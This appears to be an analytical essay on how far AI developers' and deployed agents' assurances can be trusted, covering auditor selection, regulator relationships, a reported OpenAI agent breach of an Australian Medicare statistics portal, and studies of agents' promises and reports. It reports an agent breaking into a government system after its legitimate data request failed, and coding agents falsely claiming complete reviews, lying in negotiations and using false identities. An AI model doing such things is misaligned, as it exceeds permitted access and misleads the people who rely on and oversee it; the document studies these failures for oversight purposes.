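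If so, outside checks could make false assurances easier to punish, even when the assessor can't publish everything it saw. But they could also become harder to arrange, because a developer may show an assessor less if it expects the assessor's notes to end up with the FTC.

### What happens when companies choose their own auditors

A developer that picks its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Suppose any competent auditor would pass 95% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, which would raise a reader's confidence that the developer is careful from 60% to 88%. But if developers can privately try three auditors whose mistakes are unrelated, and publish only a pass, about 49% of careless developers will get at least one. Nearly all careful developers will too, so the ratio drops to about 2 and the reader's confidence rises only to 75%.

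Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested what happens when companies lose this choice, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor's report went to the state's pollution regulator. For two years, the researchers put about half of 473 plants, selected at random, under new rules, while the rest carried on as before. Under the new rules:

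- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee
- engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules also reported more truthfully under the new ones, so incompetence alone doesn't explain the old reports.

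The plants then reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. The regulator could order a plant to close, so an honest report gave the owner a good reason to clean up.

AI developers have the same conflict of interest when they hire their own auditors under the Joint Commitment. They could instead pay into a central fund that hires the auditors, as in the trial. A second team could also recheck a random sample of an auditor's work, for example by reading some of the same logs without knowing what the auditor had concluded. But the trial tested all the changes together, so it doesn't show whether central payment would work without the repeat measurements.

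Random assignment would be harder to copy because few organisations can examine a frontier developer, whereas Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke from a chimney. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to The Decoder. Choosing at random from two or three assessors would give a developer less opportunity to shop around, but each assessor would still need to stay on good terms with most of the industry.

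An AI auditor's findings are also harder to verify than a pollution auditor's. An engineer can measure the particulates again and compare the result with a legal limit. AI auditors have no comparable measure of whether controls are "robust", and a model that can detect a test may pass it every time and still misbehave in use. Repeating an audit can expose invented results, but it won't reveal a flaw in a test that both teams trust.

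Even an honest audit might not change what a developer does. A board committee that receives a bad report can order fixes or accept the risk. The developer's incentive to improve would be more like that of the Gujarat plants if the report also went to someone who could delay a release or cancel a large contract.

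## Why trust built in a relationship does not carry over to wider oversight

A regulator or evaluator that works closely with a developer may have good reasons to trust it. It has seen how the developer handles bad news, and both sides want to keep working together. Outsiders may not have the same grounds for trust. A developer may have a strong reason to be honest with a government institute it deals with every week, but hardly any reason to be honest with a hospital. The hospital therefore can't assume the developer's assurances are sound just because the institute works with the developer.

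### How a group keeps its members honest without courts

In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants from the Maghreb, in north-west Africa, traded around the Mediterranean through agents in distant ports. An agent could steal from a cargo or lie about the price it fetched, and the merchant would struggle to prove it in court. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), the economist Avner Greif argues from the merchants' surviving letters that they solved this problem by telling one another how agents behaved, hiring agents only from their own group, and refusing to hire anyone who had cheated any of its members.

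Merchants had a selfish reason to boycott an agent who had cheated others but never them. An agent with a good name who cheats loses both his present job and his chance of working for other merchants later. A known cheat has already lost that chance, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie later disputed Greif's reading of the letters, arguing that the traders also relied on courts, and Greif defended his reading. His model shows how a system of boycotts could work even if the real traders had legal help.

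Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) studies groups whose members rarely meet the same partner twice. Members can cooperate in a group of any size if everyone carries an accurate label showing whether they are in good standing. Without such labels, the only deterrent is a chain reaction in which people who have been cheated start cheating others, until the cheating reaches the person who started it. In a large group this takes a long time, and a single mistake can destroy cooperation for everybody.

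### Why a larger group needs rules

In *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, Avinash Dixit (2003) examined how the size of a trading community affects honesty. He placed traders around a circle and assumed that news of cheating is less likely to reach traders who are further away. All traders can be honest with one another only if the circle is small enough. Beyond that size, only near neighbours stay honest with each other, and the distance over which they do so is likely to shrink further as the circle grows, because a cheat increasingly meets people who haven't heard about him.

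A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Regulators sit in a circle, and each has an 80% chance of passing news about a developer to the next. The news travels halfway round in both directions. A developer gains 20 by misleading one regulator. Its future dealings with the others are worth 50 in total, split evenly among them, and any regulator that hears the news stops cooperating.

| Other regulators | Average share that hear the news | What the developer loses |
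|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72% | 36 |
| 10 | 54% | 27 |
| 16 | 42% | 21 |
| 30 | 26% | 13 |
| 100 | 8% | 4 |

The developer does better by being honest when there are up to 16 other regulators, but by misleading the first regulator when there are 30. On average, news of the deception never reaches more than about eight regulators, so enlarging an already large group mostly adds regulators who haven't heard it.

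The size of the group matters more for facts that people share in confidence, such as an evaluator's impression that a safety team has no power, than for public failures, which a newspaper can report to the whole group at once.

In *Lawlessness and Economics* (2004), Dixit contrasts relation-based governance, in which people rely on those they know, with rule-based governance, in which they rely on public rules and someone to enforce them. He compares their costs, following the economist John Shuhe Li. Relationships cost little to start, but each extra one costs more because newcomers are less familiar. Rules are expensive to set up, but adding another person costs little. If the first relationship costs 1, the second 2 and so on, 15 relationships cost 120. If rules cost 100 to set up and 2 per member, they cost 130 for 15 members. For 30 members, the relationships cost 465 and the rules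 160.

### What stops trust from transferring

A developer may be honest with one regulator to protect their future dealings, but that honesty may not extend to everyone else, for several reasons:

- Outsiders can't see how the developer behaves, so they don't know when to withdraw their cooperation.
- The people whom a failure would harm have no part in the relationship. They may have no cooperation to withdraw, and the regulator may forgive a lapse that they wouldn't.
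- The contacts leave. Their successors haven't seen each other keep any promises, and may not know what their predecessors agreed.
- The regulator would lose access to the developer by objecting, so it keeps its objections private.
- Each new regulator has to start again, because it can't observe what the earlier ones learned.

The fear of losing access also makes a regulator's silence less informative. Suppose a regulator never objects publicly to careful developers and objects to only 10% of careless ones. Its silence then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so a hospital that was 60% confident that a developer is careful should become only about 63% confident. If the regulator would object to 80% of careless developers, the ratio would be 5 and the hospital's confidence would rise to 88%. The hospital therefore needs to know what the regulator would do if it found a problem, as well as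 how well the regulator knows the company.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages:

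| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security weaknesses to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
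| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent did see unpublished aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September and criticised the delay and how OpenAI had reported the breach.

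OpenAI had already been in contact with the Australian government before it was due to meet Treasurer Jim Chalmers on 18 September 2025. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had offered OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, a meeting on 3 June. Treasury officials met OpenAI staff that month, according to the Australian Treasury's *Meeting Brief* (2025), which prepared Chalmers for the September meeting. Capital Brief's *Jim Chalmers to meet OpenAI strategy chief after company's UK push* identified Kwon as the person Chalmers would meet.

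Kwon was scheduled to meet Katy Gallagher, then responsible for finance, the next day. Officials consulted Services Australia when they wrote the Department of Finance's *Ministerial Meeting Brief* (2025), but the brief doesn't establish that the meeting took place. In November 2026 Gallagher, as minister for government services, released the emails about the breach. In April 2026 OpenAI had also begun briefing Australia and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance on its models' hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities*.

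The released parts of both 2025 briefs mostly concern investment, skills, data centres and government purchasing, where each side wanted something from the other. Dawn's *ChatGPT maker strikes deal on $4.6bn AI centre in Australia* (2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI agreed to develop an A$7 billion computing centre in Sydney with the data-centre company NextDC, and that the government welcomed the jobs. Good relations over a data centre did not get OpenAI's security team into the habit of telling the Australian government when an agent misbehaved.

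Kwon appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said that OpenAI had waited to understand the facts first. Asked why nobody had contacted ministers directly, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for "technical counterparties", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. So the staff who knew about the breach were separate from those who knew the ministers. This is a simpler explanation than deliberate concealment, though outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI also hoped to avoid attention.

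Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. Even a government with several lines of contact to the company could not see the breach for itself. People whose taxes pay for Medicare had no dealings with OpenAI that they could break off, unless they were its customers.

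The case gives less support to the idea that governments keep quiet to protect their access. Australia wanted American AI companies to invest, but Albanese still rebuked OpenAI in public, complained to Altman and set up a task force. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Altman declined to attend the hearing. Not all of the staff who had dealt with Australia had left, since Kwon himself came to apologise.

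The committee heard new assurances that it could not check. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training, would notify affected organisations even before it understood an incident, and had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. He also said that OpenAI uses a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to improve alignment. Like the 20% that OpenAI promised its superalignment team in 2023, this figure means little until outsiders know what the company counts towards it.

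Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, "and we have looked". He said it would report any such activity within days of detecting it. That promise doesn't cover the time before detection, which in OpenAI's case was nearly eight weeks. Both companies told the committee they would welcome a duty to report incidents. Under a legal duty, a new security employee would at least know when and where to report, regardless of who knew the minister.

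### Access by invitation

Governments have set up institutes to test advanced models, but the institutes usually need the developer's permission. At the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not given Britain's institute this access. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not go through a separate process in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. This is reasonable for a company, given the rising cost of relationships that Li and Dixit describe, but it leaves British officials dependent on an institute in another country.

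Access also came late for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model whose delayed safety report angered British parliamentarians. Google told *Time* that it had shared the model with Britain's institute only after releasing it to the public. The institute could still find faults, but users might already have encountered them.

The agreements that followed are mostly between one government and one developer. Britain's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI includes sharing technical information with the British institute, but it is not legally binding. In 2026 the Australian Government signed a memorandum with Anthropic that provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic said it would share findings about its models' abilities and risks and take part in joint evaluations. The Australian Government has a separate memorandum with Microsoft, under which the two "intend to cooperate"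 on safety research. An official who learns how quickly Anthropic reports incidents still does not know how quickly Microsoft does.

These agreements also mix oversight with other business. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Meeting Brief* (2026) for the 1 April meeting with Amodei advised ministers to encourage Anthropic's investment in Australia and to recognise the new memorandum. Australian security agencies have since called for developers to be able to train models in the country, so that the government gains "access and influence". A government that hopes to gain influence this way risks losing that chance if it makes things difficult for developers.

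Claude Mythos Preview made the question of who gets access more urgent, because its hacking abilities led Anthropic to share it only with chosen partners. Anthropic announced the model in April, but Australia's access made news only in early June, according to *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), Australian MP Kate Chaney's summary of a press article. A government still waiting for access had to take Anthropic's word, or another government's, for how dangerous the model was. Anthropic had a security reason to keep the list short, but that reason does not make its choices easier for excluded governments to check.

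The same summary mentions an order in which Trump asked developers to voluntarily submit powerful models for government cybersecurity tests before release. Even if a developer agrees, a favourable test result helps a foreign hospital only if someone publishes it in enough detail to show what the testers examined.

Australia and Britain have an agreement under which their institutes aim to exchange information about AI risks and testing methods, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). This could spare Australia from repeating some of Britain's work, if developers let the British institute share what it found. The agreement is less helpful to countries outside it.

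### When officials change

Private assurances are especially easy to lose when officials change, because the new officials may have no record of them. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer held nine closed-door forums on AI, where technology executives spoke to senators. Hickok and Rotenberg write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that neither the press nor the public could assess the executives' claims, and that the Senate released no comprehensive record. A senator who takes office in January 2027 can't easily look up what the executives promised.

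Many of the people in Washington who oversee developers are about to be replaced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. New committee chairs may have had few dealings with developers or remember assurances that disappointed them.

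Democrats also won the attorney general's offices in Iowa and Kansas, two of the states that sued OpenAI in October. The new attorneys general will inherit those lawsuits. Even if they drop them, the complaints and any evidence on file will remain. An understanding between an executive and the previous attorney general would leave a successor much less to use.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

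The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a $200 million contract with Anthropic. The two had worked together closely, since Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Their later dispute began over assurances that Anthropic wanted from the department, though commentators sometimes describe it as a buyer refusing to believe a developer's assurances.

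Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic demanded assurances that the department would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The department rejected any restrictions and wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic was unwilling to rely on the law and the department's good faith alone.

Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

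The government initially argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude from outside. It later conceded in a California court that the company had no such access to models running in national security systems. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, and pointed to the company's criticism of the government in the press. The judge in that case ruled for Anthropic in August because the law required sabotage or subversion by an adversary, which does not include enforcing a contract in good faith.

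A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, under a law with a broader definition of risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that two of the three judges counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating the product. They thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might prevent Claude from doing work the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that its motives did not matter.

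The ruling didn't find that Anthropic had lied. A developer can be entirely believable and still worry a customer who believes it will put its own limits first. Anthropic's refusal to yield to a powerful buyer may reassure people who fear AI surveillance, but it also gave the Pentagon a reason to look elsewhere. Trust in a developer is therefore hard to transfer between parties that want the developer to do different things.

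### What Boeing's regulator missed

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft, but had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf.

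The FAA delegated more of that work to Boeing as the project went on. It first handed over about a third of the plans for showing that the aircraft met safety rules, and by late 2016 it had handed over nearly nine-tenths, according to a 2020 report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general. A second report, in 2021, found that FAA engineers did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA staff who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful during development.

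In its final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had sometimes known of problems and not told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists on other safety questions at Boeing's urging. The committee's Republican leaders did not endorse the report, but the inspector general's account of what FAA engineers didn't know supports its central concern.

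Passengers had no part in this relationship and could not see which checks Boeing had done itself. Most foreign regulators could not see this either. They had largely accepted the FAA's certification instead of repeating the work, which saved them a great deal of effort but relied on the FAA's judgement being sound. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and European regulators carried out their own review before letting it fly again.

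Delegation alone can't explain the 737 MAX crashes. US airlines had very few passenger deaths in the preceding decade, while the FAA was delegating widely. Boeing's engineers also knew things about its aircraft that no agency could practically learn from scratch. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and banned managers from interfering with them.

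The FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft, and Boeing could not sell it without a certificate. An AI institute that depends on a company's invitation usually has no such power, so it has even less protection than the FAA had against becoming too close to the company it examines. But it also has less responsibility for the company's product than a regulator that has formally approved it.

### When a good relationship helps everyone else

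*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) makes the best-known case for cooperation between regulators and companies. Regulators who start with persuasion can learn about problems early and draw on the company's expertise. If they treat every company as a suspect, managers stop volunteering information and do only what the rules require. The Medicare breach supports part of this argument. Australia could not have demanded records of an incident it had no reason to suspect, and it learned of the breach because OpenAI chose to send an email, though the email was late and badly addressed.

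Ayres and Braithwaite proposed backing persuasion with a pyramid of penalties, from advice at the bottom through warnings and fines to the loss of a licence at the top. A regulator moves up when a company doesn't cooperate and back down when it does. The company has a reason to be frank at the advice stage because it knows that penalties can follow. An institute whose only response is to stop working with the developer has far fewer ways to escalate, and would hurt itself by using the one it has.

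They also saw that a friendly regulator might start to protect the company. They proposed giving a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations, and the same right to take the company to court. In AI, a patients' organisation might see an institute's findings about a medical model and be able to sue if the developer misled patients. The group might need staff who can handle confidential material, because of the security details involved. The developer would then have to consider people who don't depend on its goodwill.

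American aviation has a confidential reporting system that also helps outsiders. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details and sends warnings to the people who can fix the problem. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty for it, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. This protection gives pilots a reason to report, and airlines with no connection to them still learn about the hazards.

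Australia could combine such a channel with the reporting duty it is considering. Developers could report near misses in confidence to a body that does not punish them, while a law required them to notify any organisation whose network their agents had entered. They would need to notify it directly and by a deadline, because it may have to fix a security flaw before anyone has decided how much the developer is to blame.

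## Assurances given by deployed AI agents

Companies increasingly let AI agents speak for them. A deployed agent is an AI system that acts for someone in the world and can make statements or promises to others. Its operator is the company or person that sets it up and gives it instructions, often using a model that a separate developer trained. Nobody can sue or fine the agent itself, so anyone who relies on its word needs to know who will answer for it. That depends on what the agent is claiming:

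| Statement | Example | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| A report on its own work | "The task is done" | Whoever supplied the agent, if the contract promises accurate work, and anyone who passes the report on as their own |
| A representation for its operator | "You qualify for a refund" | The operator, if the customer reasonably relied on it |
| A promise of its own conduct | "I will not share this" | The operator, if it authorised the promise or made the agent appear to have authority; otherwise probably nobody |

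### Reports of finished work

A programmer may leave an agent to repair some software and come back to read its report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 such reports from real sessions and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. In another session they describe, an agent claimed that its repair ensured a database would have the tables it needed, but the user restarted the server and saw the same errors. The agent found only after the user challenged it that its new code discarded every instruction for creating the tables.

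Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to check a billing service for security flaws. The files were short enough for every model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file. The table shows the results for four of the models and for all 12 together:

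| Model | Runs | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All 12 models | 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

These counts give a rough likelihood ratio for the claim "I reviewed everything". Suppose all 366 agents that opened every file made this claim. Of the 774 agents that did not, 409 (53%) also made it, so the ratio is 1 / 0.53, or about 1.9. Only 366 of the 775 claims, or 47%, would then be true. Agents that made the claim falsely missed the defects the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

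Developers also publish their own measurements. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide by the commercial blog Digital Applied to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. This is a great improvement, but in the test that measured something different, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. A customer who knew only the 4.6% figure could trust the model far too much with a long review. Smyth and colleagues note that other system cards acknowledge the problem, but they quote no rate from those cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour it found, and in the card for Opus 5, Anthropic concedes that the model can pass on claims from its helper agents without verifying them.

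Someone who has the agent's log can check its report afterward. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of what the agent did. On 419 real reports, it scored 93% on a measure that combines the share of bad reports a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The same underlying model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. The programmer's customers usually don't have the log, so if the programmer tells them that the code has passed a full review, they should hold the programmer to that statement, whether a person or an AI did the review.

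### Representations for the operator

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for C$1,630 in total and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

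In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Moffatt, the customer, had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's answer was wrong, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812, including interest and fees.

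The tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as the airline's own statement, as it would have treated a misprint on an ordinary web page. It therefore did not have to decide whether a chatbot can intend or understand anything.

The decision has limited authority because the tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia and does not bind other courts. The legal scholar Steve Hedley called the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis (Hedley, 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, sees it as a small step from earlier law on automated tools that follow a fixed program. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but did not produce them, so a company that does produce its terms might limit its liability.

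A later American case shows how a company might avoid liability for what its chatbot says. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and the journalist had not believed the claim. But that was a defamation case about a general-purpose chatbot, and an airline would find it harder to argue that customers should not believe its own chatbot about its own fares. California has also limited the argument that Air Canada tried. Since January 2026, a company there can't defend itself against a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

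### Promises an agent has no means of keeping

An agent may promise to do something that its software does not allow. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot that offers to remind a user tomorrow but will not run again until the user writes to it. They sent 293 requests of this kind, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", to four small open-weight models that had no tools for acting later. In 46% of the responses, the model promised something impossible or claimed to have already done it. The automated checker that produced this figure was sometimes too strict, but the rate was at least 31.5% after correcting for this.

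The failure rate of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was only 4.4% of responses, mostly because the model explained what it couldn't do. It was also the judge, so some of the responses it graded were its own. Telling the small models plainly that they could not act between messages cut their failure rate to 25%. When the researchers gave them a scheduling tool instead, they still sometimes promised a reminder without setting one.

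A deployed AI agent may make a promise it has no way to keep, and the recipient can't tell this from the wording. "A colleague will call you back" depends on whether the operator has given the agent a way to alert a colleague. "I will not share this" depends on who can read the transcript, which the operator decides and the agent may not know.

Someone other than the recipient may be able to cancel an AI agent's promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested agents in simulated workplace chats. Larger models dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to, even if they had not made the promise to that person. A supplier whose customer's agent promises to keep a price confidential should therefore ask who else can give that agent instructions.

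### Whether agents keep promises in games

Experiments on promises that agents were able to keep have mostly used games with invented payoffs. In these studies, a "broken promise" is any action that differs from the one announced, whatever the reason.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games with groups of three to five players. They told each model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked for its real choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29% for the smallest Qwen model to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models departed 73% of the time when they could gain by it without hurting the group, and 38% of the time when the gain would come at the group's expense.

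These rates probably exaggerate how often an agent would break its word in ordinary business. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen to promise anything. The researchers also told the models to maximise their outcome. Students in the experiments on human promises wrote their own messages and had no such instruction.

The same group removed the first of these problems in a second study. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let three models make their own announcements in groups of five. In each round an agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted, and afterwards it saw what everyone had done. The researchers ran each combination of players and game 20 times for 10 rounds. When all five players used the same model, the share of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

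| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%: everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort | 62%: one player must bear a cost or everyone loses |
| GPT-5.2 | 15%: the same effort game | 97%: diners split a restaurant bill equally |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10%: fishermen share a lake that collapses if they overfish | 99%: a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go |

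The effort game and the restaurant game fit the theory of cheap talk. In the effort game, a promise to work hard is self-committing, because if the others believe it and work hard too, the player gains by keeping it. In the restaurant game, a player does better with the expensive dish whatever the others order, so a player who says "I'll have the cheap one" has no reason to order it.

Repeated play made some agents more truthful, though not always more cooperative. When one Claude agent played the restaurant game with four GPT agents, nearly all of them at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they announced and ordered the expensive dish. A Llama agent that joined four Claude agents ordered the cheap dish when they announced that they would. As a result, it earned an average of 0.02 per round, compared with 2.62 for each of the others. A company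 that sends an agent to deal with other companies' agents should therefore test how readily its own agent believes them.

### Whether agents tell the truth when they bargain

Researchers who study negotiating agents have to separate lies from ordinary bargaining tactics. *PieArena* (2026) counts a statement as a lie if the agent presents an invented fact as true, such as a boss's refusal that never happened, or misstates its own limits or alternatives. An agent can therefore keep its highest price secret without lying, as long as it does not state a false one.

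AI agents have lied in negotiations and in bids for work. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models claimed to have alternative offers that did not exist, and OpenAI's o4-mini did this most often. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding for work behaved deceptively more than 84% of the time when their instructions did not mention deception. When explicitly permitted to deceive, they included more falsehoods but did not win more often.

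An operator can make its agent less honest without asking it to lie. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training agents to get better deals made them stronger bargainers but less truthful. The operator might see only that its sales had improved. If a seller's agent tells a buyer that another customer has offered more, the buyer should give the claim very little weight unless the seller itself will confirm it.

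### Why an agent has little reputation to lose

Customers may not recognise an agent that has cheated them, even if they would recognise a company that had. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied online communities whose members can abandon a name with a bad reputation and return under a new one. If the community trusts newcomers immediately, a cheat loses nothing by starting again, so all newcomers, including honest ones, have to earn trust first.

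Suppose an agent would gain 20 by cheating a customer, and that being trusted is worth 10 per period to its operator. An agent that cheats and returns under a new name loses only the business it would have done while earning trust again. With a discount factor of 0.95, it loses about 18.5 over two periods without trust, which is too little to deter it, and about 27 over three, which is enough. Every honest agent that enters the market must then also go three periods without trust.

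False names are already a practical problem. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities with a real software maintainer, someone who looks after programs that others rely on. A maintainer who stops trusting one name can't be sure the next stranger isn't the same agent. Friedman and Resnick suggested free identifiers that each person can obtain only once. For agents, tying the identifier to the operator would make more sense, because an operator could otherwise register a thousand agents and discard each one that got caught.

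An agent may change while keeping the same name, because developers keep replacing the model behind it. The rate of dishonest summaries fell from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% for Fable 5, so an older model's record can be very misleading. Updates can also make some behaviour worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but those about surveillance and influence operations worse.

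Instructions and safeguards also affect how an agent behaves. In a game about sharing natural resources, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) found that 44% of agents' stated intentions were false when they had no permission to lie, and 65% when they had it. So a guest can infer little about how one hotel's agent will behave from another hotel's good experience with the same model. The same model can also have different names, as with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* differ in their safeguards.

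An agent that keeps no memory and earns no money has no future dealings to protect, so it may lose nothing when someone catches it breaking an assurance. Agents can respond to consequences they remember. In the restaurant game, five Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round and only 6% in the second, after seeing the results. But each new game started with a blank memory. The operator and the developer remember past dealings and have business to lose, so concern for reputation can discipline them much more than it can the agent.

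### What repeated testing can show

A counterparty can test an AI agent's promise 300 times under the same conditions in an afternoon, which is impossible with a chief executive's promise. If the agent breaks its promise with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is about 4.9%. If the true rate were 1% or more, 300 trials without a failure would therefore occur less than 5% of the time, which is what statisticians mean when they put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

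| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A broken-promise rate below 1% may still be too high. An agent that makes 10,000 promises a day and breaks 20 of them would have about a 55% chance of keeping every promise in a 300-trial test.

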